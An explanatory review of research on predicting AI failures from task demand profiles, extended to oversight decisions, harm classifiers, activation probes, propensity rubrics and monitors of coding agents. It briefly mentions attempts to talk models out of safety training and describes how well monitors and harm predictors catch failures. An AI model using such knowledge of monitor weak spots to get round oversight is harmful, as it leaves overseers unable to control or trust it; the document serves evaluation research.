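Here g is the chance of guessing correctly, and S combines only the abilities and demands. A question with ten options would have a success probability of at least 0.1, and an open-ended question would have a success probability of S.

### Four different claims about one failure

Suppose a system fails a contract law question with a high demand for legal knowledge. People might make any of the following claims about the failure, and each needs different evidence.

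| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The system will probably fail this question | Accurate forecasts on questions held out from training |
| Feature importance | The assessor relies heavily on the knowledge level | A drop in the assessor's accuracy without correct knowledge levels |
| Diagnosis | The system failed because it lacks the legal knowledge | Failures on other questions that need this knowledge and little else, and successes on similar questions that don't |
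| Intervention | The system would succeed if someone supplied the legal rule | A new run with the rule included |

The trained assessors provide good evidence that demand profiles can predict failures. But an accurate prediction doesn't show why the system failed, because a demand can accompany failure without causing it. For example, questions that need advanced legal knowledge may also have longer case descriptions, and the system may fail because it loses track of the details.

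Feature importance does not close this gap, because it describes the assessor. Shuffling one scale's values changes the forest's predictions but not the subject system's answers. Overlap between scales also makes the ranking hard to interpret, as it did for the annotated meta-features. In the supplement, mind modelling has the lowest importance, but few questions in the collection depend on it, so its rank is no reason to think that systems are good at it.

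Calibrating knowns and unknowns was the most important scale when averaged over the assessors, probably because the annotator gives high levels on this scale to questions that are hard for other reasons. It is less likely that many systems fail because they can't tell what they know, since most of the questions ask only for an answer, not a confidence estimate, and recognising its own ignorance is unlikely to help a system solve a chemistry question. The ranking of scales by importance also had a correlation of 0.718 with their ranking by plain correlation with success, so importance adds only a modest amount of information to the correlations.

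The ability profiles are better evidence for diagnosis because they vary between systems in ways that make sense. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge abilities depended mostly on model size, while models trained to reason at length had higher abilities in logical and quantitative reasoning. A profile that repeated one difficulty score 18 times would not show this pattern. The reasoning models also did better on mind modelling, which surprised the researchers, but that estimate is uncertain because it is based on few questions. These comparisons are observational, and models from different companies also differ in training data and many other ways.

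### Demands that rise together

Each curve uses only questions where no other demand is higher, but the rule allows ties, so a curve does not isolate one demand. A question whose highest demands are logic and formal knowledge, both at level 4, counts towards both curves. According to the supplement, the 18 curves contain 50,590 entries from 16,108 questions, so each question counts towards about three curves on average. A typical failure therefore lowers about three ability estimates, even if only one of the abilities was lacking.

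This would distort the profile of a hypothetical system that reasons well but has gaps in its mathematical knowledge. The system succeeds on 90% of level 4 logic questions that need little mathematics, but only 30% of those that also need level 4 mathematics.

| Share of level 4 logic questions that also need level 4 mathematics | Success rate at level 4 for logic |
|---|---|
| 80% | 42% |
| 20% | 78% |

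With the first mix of questions, the system succeeds on fewer than half of those at level 4, so its estimated logical ability would probably be below 4. With the second mix, the estimate for the same system would be above 4.

This qualifies a major claim in Zhou and colleagues' preprint, that ability is a property of the system and doesn't vary with the distribution of tasks. Their example of copying the level 5 questions shows only that the number of questions at each level hardly affects the ability estimates. The other demands those questions make still affect them, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that the estimates depend on correlations between demands in the collection.

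The researchers also checked the profiles on a smaller collection, after removing most of the questions whose demands closely resembled those of other questions. The remaining 6,179 questions gave similar profiles, so the estimates do not depend on near-duplicates. However, both collections come from the same 20 benchmarks and share their unusual combinations of demands, so questions from a new source would be a stricter test.

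The curves give hardly any basis for attributing a failure to weak spatio-physical reasoning. Among questions where no other demand was higher, it was the only scale on which success did not tend to fall as the level rose. Zhou and colleagues put this down to a shortage of spatial questions. Until there are more, a low spatial ability in a profile is weak evidence of a spatial weakness.

### Estimating all the abilities together

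Burden and others proposed a way of dividing the blame in *Inferring capabilities from task performance with Bayesian triangulation* (2023). Their models, known as measurement layouts, specify how a system's abilities and a question's demands combine to produce success. The researcher starts with a probability distribution over the abilities, p(a), and updates it with all the results z together:

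p(a | z) ∝ p(a) Πᵢ P(zᵢ | a, dᵢ)

The forecast for a new question is the probability of success averaged over the abilities that remain plausible.

A simplified example shows how this differs from separate curves. A question needs both legal knowledge and logic, and before the test a system has a 50% chance of having each, independently. If the system fails, it could lack only knowledge, only logic, or both. These cases are equally likely, so there is a two-in-three chance that it lacks knowledge and the same chance that it lacks logic. If it then succeeds on a question that needs only logic and can't be guessed, it must have the logic, so missing knowledge explains the first failure. With separate curves, the first failure would count fully against both abilities, and the later success would correct only the curve for logic.

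A measurement layout also shows how uncertain each ability estimate is, whereas an ability profile gives a single number for each ability. But someone has to specify in advance how demands combine. If the designer specifies that strength in one ability can't compensate for weakness in another, and it actually can, the model may attribute a failure to the wrong ability with high confidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that experts had to build these models and annotate the questions, and that the earlier work covered a narrower set of abilities, such as navigation and vision. Their own annotations could remove some of this work, and in the supplement they suggest combining the demand levels with an approach of this kind.

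*Towards explainable evaluation* (Drapal and others, 2024) instead extracts readable rules from a trained assessor to identify regions where the system's performance is predictable. With demand levels as inputs, one rule might be that the system succeeds less than 20% of the time when formal knowledge and logical reasoning are both at least 4 and unguessability is at least 90 (an invented example). Such a rule can include a combination of demands that is harder than either alone, which 18 separate abilities can't express.

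An engineer can use the rule to send those questions to a person, and check it by counting how often the system succeeds on new questions that meet the rule's conditions. The rule only summarizes patterns the assessor found, so if two demands usually rise together, it may be based on the one that doesn't cause the failures. Measurement layouts are therefore more useful for finding out what a system lacks, while extracted rules are more useful for deciding when not to use it.

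### Failures on easy questions and successes on hard ones

Some results don't fit the profile. The fitted curves often start well below 100% at level 0, especially for weak systems. Zhou and colleagues interpret this starting value as a base reliability that is independent of the demands. The oldest models, for example, often repeated the prompt instead of answering it. A lack of reasoning or knowledge doesn't explain such failures, and the term "base reliability" only describes them.

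GPT-4o also failed some questions of moderate difficulty. One contains a short passage about the Estonian politician Siim Kallas and asks which position he held after he was foreign minister. People and GPT-4o both rated the question's highest demand, everyday knowledge, at 3. Zhou and colleagues suggest that in such cases a lower demand on another scale may be close to or above the model's ability. This is possible, since abilities differ between scales. But the question itself may be faulty, because the passage gives no dates for Kallas's posts in Estonia and a reader can't work out their order.

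Sensitivity to wording is a more general limit. Two versions of a question that differ by a few words would normally get identical profiles, so if a system answers one correctly and fails the other, the profiles can't explain why. The same applies when a system gives different answers to the same question on two runs.

At the other end of the scale, GPT-4o correctly answered a question about how to serve court papers on a university, although people and GPT-4o both rated its knowledge demand at 5. One such success isn't evidence against the profile, because a system with an ability of 4.3 and the standard logistic slope should still answer 33% of level 5 questions correctly. Guessing raises that chance, since the question has nine options and the characteristic curves don't account for guessing. GPT-4o could also have memorized the answer if the question was in its training data.

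Guessing also affects comparisons between abilities. If most questions on one scale are multiple-choice and most on another are open-ended, the first ability will look higher even when the system is equally weak at both. Even without guessing, a system is about as likely to fail as to succeed on a question whose demand is close to its ability. The profile is most informative when the gap between ability and demand is large, and a result that contradicts the prediction from a large gap is a good reason to check the question and its annotation.

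### OlymMATH Easy and Hard

OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad-style mathematics problems from 2025, is a good test of how far a demand profile can explain a drop in performance. It has an easy set and a hard set. The 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, one of the 15 subject systems, answered 61.8% of the easy set correctly and 13.3% of the hard set.

Zhou and colleagues' annotations of the easy set put the demands for logical and quantitative reasoning mostly at level 3, with a fair number of questions at level 4. The hard set has more questions at level 4 and a few at level 5. The demand for forming new concepts also rises, from a mixture of levels 3 and 4 to mostly 4. The demand for formal knowledge is high in both sets. The researchers conclude that the model's performance fell so far because the demands increased in the range where its abilities lie and its curve is steepest.

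The change in demands fits the direction of the drop, but the size of the drop needs more explaining. If only one demand mattered and the curve had the standard slope, a rise of one level would take the model from 61.8% to 37%. A fall to 13.3% would need a rise of about 2.4 levels, and no demand seems to have risen that much on average. The model's actual curve may be steeper than the standard one, or several demands may have combined to cause the failures.

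Atypicality, volume and the metacognitive demands also rose, so they are candidate explanations too. Zhou and colleagues say that atypicality and volume do not seem to have been decisive, but elsewhere in the supplement they list the same two sets among examples where the added difficulty often comes partly from factors other than reasoning. The two sets contain different problems, so the comparison can't separate these influences.

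The researchers add that systems with much higher or lower abilities might drop by less than 10 percentage points. If the change in log odds were the same for every system, one that solved 99.5% of the easy set would solve 95% of the hard set, and one that solved 5% would solve 0.5%. However, a single difficulty score predicts the same pattern. The results would favour the profile only if they showed something a single score can't predict, such as two systems that do equally well on the easy set but differently on the hard set because their reasoning abilities differ.

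### Changing one demand at a time

A few comparisons come closer to an experiment. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Shojaee and others, tested models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The researchers could add discs without changing the rules. Performance collapsed beyond a certain size, which the researchers took as evidence that the models weren't really reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that the larger puzzles mainly increased volume, while the reasoning demands stayed in the middle of the scale.

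Volume alone could cause the collapse, even if the system chose each move as well in large puzzles as in small ones. Solving the puzzle with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. A system that gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would solve the five-disc puzzle 97% of the time and the ten-disc puzzle 36% of the time. But the annotations for these puzzles also vary widely in attention, comprehension and atypicality. Puzzle size therefore changes several demands together, and we cannot conclude from the study that volume alone caused the collapse.

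One part of OMEGA, a large set of mathematics problems, has familiar and unfamiliar versions of its problem types. Zhou and colleagues found that the versions differed in atypicality but were almost equal in the other demands, and they attribute the worse results on the unfamiliar versions to atypicality. This is stronger evidence than OlymMATH provides because fewer demands changed, though the versions still contain different problems and atypicality is hard to judge.

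Other researchers edit the questions. The supplement describes work by Zhu and others, who paraphrased problems or added context and answer choices. Zhou and colleagues compare this to raising the demands for verbal comprehension and for attention. Such edits can show that a change in the question causes a change in the result. To test a demand profile, a researcher would also need to annotate both versions and confirm that only the intended demand level changed.

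The exam question about the copper contraceptive coil would suit such an experiment. A researcher could add a sentence stating that Wilson disease rules out the coil, which should lower the knowledge demand and leave most other demands unchanged. A control version would include an equally long medical fact that doesn't help. The system would answer each version many times, because one changed answer could be due to chance. If only the useful fact raised the success rate, missing knowledge would be a good explanation of the original failures. The researcher would still need to check that the added sentence didn't also make the answer easier to guess.

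Even that result would not be specific to demand profiles, since a useful hint makes almost any question easier. A stronger test would use two systems, one that lacks knowledge and one that lacks judgement according to their ability profiles. Both would answer many questions in two versions, one that supplies a missing fact and one that helps the system weigh the options. If the profiles identify the real causes of failure, the first system should gain more from the facts and the second more from the help with judgement. A single difficulty score gives no reason to expect that difference.

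## Do these descriptions work for unsafe outputs and agent tasks?

An assessor's estimate is useful only if the person or program overseeing an AI system acts on it, by letting the system handle a request, routing the request to another system, or sending it to a person. For questions with right and wrong answers, the best choice follows from the estimate and the harm or expense each option could cause. The same reasoning applies to unsafe outputs and to agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. But there is less evidence for both, and the descriptions covered so far leave out many of the causes of failure.

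### Run, route or review

Suppose an error costs C, a review by a person costs c, and a review always prevents the error. If the system succeeds with probability p, running it without review costs (1 − p)C on average. Review is cheaper when

c < (1 − p)C, or equivalently p < 1 − c/C

With C = 10 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.9. If the reviewer catches only a share r of errors, review is less useful and the threshold falls to 1 − c/(rC), which is 0.8 when r = 0.5.

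A third option is to route the task to a second system. If that system costs k more to run and succeeds with probability p₂, its average cost is k + (1 − p₂)C. The table uses invented probabilities, with C = 10, c = 1 and k = 0.2.

| p, first system | p₂, second system | Cost of running the first | Cost of routing to the second | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Run |
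| 0.80 | 0.95 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | Route |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | Review |

Poor calibration leads to the wrong choice when it moves an estimate across the threshold. Suppose an assessor gives 1,000 requests a 92% chance of success, but the system succeeds on only 80% of them. The overseer runs them all without review, and the 200 errors cost 2,000, twice as much as reviewing every request. If the estimate is 85% and the true rate is 97%, the overseer reviews them all, which costs 1,000 and prevents errors that would have cost 300. An estimate of 30% for requests with a true rate of 60% does no harm, because the overseer should review them either way.

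The expected calibration error includes all gaps between predicted and observed success rates, even those that don't affect a decision. An overseer should therefore check calibration near the threshold in use. In the *Nature* study, the fine-tuned assessor gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 90% or higher chance of success far more often than the profile assessor did, so using a 90% threshold with each would have led to very different amounts of review.

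### Harm on an easy task

For unsafe outputs, the rule has the same form. If h is the probability of a harmful output, review is cheaper when h > c/C. The difficulty is in estimating h. A request for a threatening letter to a witness requires little knowledge or reasoning, and almost any language model could write one. Whether harm follows depends mainly on whether the system complies:

P(harmful output) = P(system complies) × P(system can do it, if it complies)

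A profile of ability demands helps only with the second factor. That factor matters for a request to write a working cyberattack, but greater ability makes harm more likely, so an assessor trained to predict correct answers could rank such requests in the wrong order. Ability demands are more useful for harm that comes from mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose.

None of the 19 scales measures how dangerous a request is or how likely a system is to comply with it, although the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence claims that its annotated questions make it possible to anticipate when models will perform "reliably and safely". *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by a co-author of the *Nature* study, describes safety as future work. The group plans to add scales for deception and goal-directedness, and to build assessors that predict whether a situation is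 safe for a given model. It also plans a scale for self-control, which might help explain why some attempts to talk a model out of its safety training succeed.

### Tendencies that can be too weak or too strong

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) took a first step by introducing rubrics for propensities, or tendencies such as caution or bias. More ability should not make a correct answer less likely, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong. In an example from the paper, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, but an overcautious system would take the $10 and a reckless one would try for the $500.

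The annotator therefore gives each instance an interval, from b_l to b_u, on a scale from −3 to +3. For a system with propensity θ, the probability of success is

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, a sets how steeply the probability of success falls near the limits, and A makes this probability 1 at the midpoint. The slope is steeper for narrow intervals. In the example, the interval for risk aversion runs from −3 to 1. With a basic slope of 1, a system with no leaning (θ = 0) has a 90% chance of choosing correctly, and a very cautious system (θ = 2) has a 17% chance. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the usual curve for ability.

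The researchers wrote rubrics for risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. They tested the last, which is the closest to hallucination, on 360 questions with accompanying passages. Half of the passages did not contain the answer. They instructed ten language models to be overcautious, neutral or overconfident about answering, and fitted random forests to predict which questions each would get right. Adding the ultracrepidarianism interval to the 18 demand levels raised the average AUROC from 0.686 to 0.703 for the overcautious models, from 0.673 to 0.689 for the neutral ones, and from 0.670 to 0.689 for the overconfident ones.

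A second test used 12 models and six of the benchmarks from the *Nature* study. Adding three propensities raised the AUROC by 0.0015 on familiar benchmarks and by 0.019 on held-out ones, where it rose for ten of the 12 models. The reported p-value for the larger gain is 0.0068, but the calculation treats the 12 models as independent even though they answered the same questions. With only six benchmarks, it is hard to know whether the gain would recur on others.

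In both tests, the assessor predicted whether an answer was correct, so neither shows that propensities predict harm. A developer's instructions can also change a model's propensities. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was 0.97 for ultracrepidarianism and 0.60 for introversion. An assessor fitted to a model under one set of instructions may therefore make wrong predictions when the instructions change.

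*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including altruism, conformity, need for power and Machiavellianism. None directly measures willingness to help with a dangerous request. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each for a particular interval, and GPT-5.1 annotated them without seeing the intended intervals. The intended and annotated intervals matched exactly on 30.5% of the questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%.

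These figures are weak evidence that the annotator can tell the levels apart. The questions are split equally among six intended intervals. Three run from −3 to 0, 1 or 2, and the other three run from −2, −1 or 0 to 3. An annotator who recognised only the direction of the bias, and always gave the middle interval for that direction, would match the intended interval exactly on a third of the questions and be within one level on the rest. The disagreements may also have arisen because GPT-4o wrote questions that did not fit their intended intervals. Romero and colleagues did not measure any AI system's propensities or test predictions.

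### Predicting harm from the prompt alone

A more direct approach is to train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless replies. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested several such classifiers on 6,998 pairs of a prompt and a reply, about 249 of them harmful. The classifiers had been trained on full pairs, but in one test they received only the prompts. In that test, between 46% and 49% of the pairs that the four better classifiers flagged were harmful. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better, since it would not have learned to rely on the reply.

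One of these classifiers found two thirds of the harmful pairs. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 166 harmful pairs and 196 safe ones, and missed 83 harmful ones. If the overseer blocks everything flagged, the system would have handled most of the blocked requests safely. If the overseer sends them to a reviewer instead, the reviews are worthwhile when a harmful output costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a review.

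The 83 missed pairs are 1.25% of those the classifier did not flag. If a harmful output is more than 80 times as bad as having to do a review, the overseer should review the unflagged requests too, and the flags save no work. To be useful in such cases, a classifier has to separate a 0.1% risk from a 2% risk. The usual calibration error is a poor test of this because it puts all predictions below 10% in one bin. An assessor that gave every request in this test a 0.1% chance of harm would have a calibration error of only 0.035, even though the true rate is 3.56%.

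The system's internal activations might give an earlier or more specific warning. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a predictor that uses the activations after the system produces the first token of its reply. An external evaluator labels the finished reply, so the predictor is trained on what the system does rather than on whether the prompt looks dangerous. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) fits a linear probe to activations from before the first token, using examples labelled harmful or benign. If those labels describe the prompts, the probe may mainly recognise dangerous requests, many of which a well-trained system would refuse.

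Developers could also use predictions to correct a system. *Learning to Stay Safe* is about adjusting fine-tuning so that it does not weaken a model's safety, and a probe's predictions could guide that adjustment. Other safety rubrics apply only after the system has acted. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), a language model writes a separate rubric for each prompt, and a judge applies it to the finished reply. *RUBAS* (2026) uses rubric scores as rewards when training agents, and reports that they behave more safely without getting worse at using tools. Neither result shows that correction would work as well with predictions instead of graded responses.

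### What an agent's instructions leave out

An agent's task is often harder than it looks from the written request. "Cancel my duplicate gym membership and get the last payment refunded" requires little knowledge or reasoning. But the website may list two memberships under different email addresses, or log the agent out halfway through. If the agent cancels the wrong membership, its mistake makes the rest of the task harder. An annotator who reads only the request cannot rate the demands that these problems add.

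*AgentOmnia* (2026), a study of how to train general-purpose agents, distinguishes ten capabilities from difficulties in the environment, such as large sets of records to reconcile or sources that contradict one another. An annotator with access to the files and tools could rate some of these environmental difficulties before the run, but difficulties the agent creates for itself appear only once it has started.

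Tools also change what a task demands of the model. According to *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), clearly specified tools reduce the need to work out which actions are possible, and software that tracks what is happening in the background reduces how much the model has to remember. An agent's demand profile would therefore have to depend on its tools as well as the task. According to the same paper, existing annotated benchmarks contain too little long-term planning and tool use, so profiles based on them describe a model on its own rather than a deployed agent.

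Human judgement of difficulty can miss these demands too. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, 76.3% of the tasks people judged hard were also hard for five AI models, but so were 44.4% of the tasks people judged easy. Many of the easy tasks required precise timing or checking what was on the screen. But on the exams studied by Li and colleagues, very few of the questions that students found easiest were hard for most models. The two studies define difficulty differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people's ratings are a worse guide to AI difficulty on agent tasks than on exams.

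### Predicting success on coding tasks

The closest test of annotated demands for agents is by Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*. They had a language model rate coding tasks on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs and how easily the agent can check its work. A linear model then turned the ratings into one difficulty β. The predicted chance of success is

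P = σ(θ_m + θ_s − β)

where θ_m is the ability of the language model and θ_s is the contribution of the scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The table gives the AUROC on new tasks from known benchmarks. The first column of figures uses only each agent's average success rate, and the others add ratings based on more and more information.

| Benchmark | Agent's average only | Problem statement | Plus repository and tests | Plus solution |
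|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.833 | 0.845 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.748 | 0.750 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 0.774 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.797 | 0.799 |

On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported faults in Python software, adding the code and tests to the problem statement improved prediction by 0.047. An overseer could often supply the code but might not have the tests, and would have no reason to run the agent if the solution already existed. On GSO, adding the problem statement did not improve prediction beyond the agent's average. GSO tasks require agents to make a program nearly as fast as an expert's version, so the difficulty depends on how good the expert's solution is. This probably explains why including that solution improved the ratings most.

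On benchmarks absent from training, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO. Embeddings scored 0.667 and 0.724, and the success rate of the agent's language model scored 0.571 and 0.637. Rubric ratings seem to transfer somewhat better than embeddings for agents too, although this is based on only two benchmarks. The method is also limited because it combines all 15 ratings into one difficulty, which, like any single score, ranks the tasks in the same order for every agent.

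The AUROCs in the first column are well above 0.5 because the test pools agents of different strength. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) examined this effect on 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, and giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806. The *Nature* study avoids the effect of pooling agents by scoring each system separately.

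Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well predictions ranked tasks by difficulty after removing differences between benchmarks. Their best set of features included text length, embeddings and a measure of how uncertain other language models were when reading a reasoning trace about the task. Predictions from this set had a rank correlation with actual difficulty of 0.399 on known benchmarks and 0.225 on new ones. With embeddings alone, the correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.017. These correlations are weak, but the researchers estimate that computing the features takes only a twenty-fifth of the tokens needed to run each task ten times.

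### A hard task or a bad run?

An agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two coding tasks that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within each task, its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every run the same estimate.

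Any assessor that receives only a description of the task has this limit. It matters little when an overseer is deciding whether to use an agent at all, but it matters more when the overseer has to decide whether to stop a run in progress. Monitors that observed the first few steps of a run had an AUROC within a task of only 0.50 to 0.55. In simulations on one set of coding tasks, a monitor needed an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 before stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved. Monitors did better late in a run, but failures were harder to foresee for stronger models, with a correlation of −0.66 between capability and AUROC within a task across 17 models.

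Choosing the right tasks helped much more. Limited to two million tokens, one model solved 53 of 500 coding tasks when it attempted them in turn. It solved about 167 when it started with the tasks that another model had solved most often relative to the tokens they required. The method also used the average number of tokens the tested model spent on each task, which an overseer would not know in advance.

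A new request has no record of earlier attempts by any model, so the overseer has to rely on a description. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted success from the words of the problem and the name of the software project, with an AUROC of 0.598 on one large collection of coding runs and 0.616 on another. On a third collection, which covered ten kinds of work, they used the subject area and a difficulty level assigned by the benchmark's creators, and the AUROC was 0.826.
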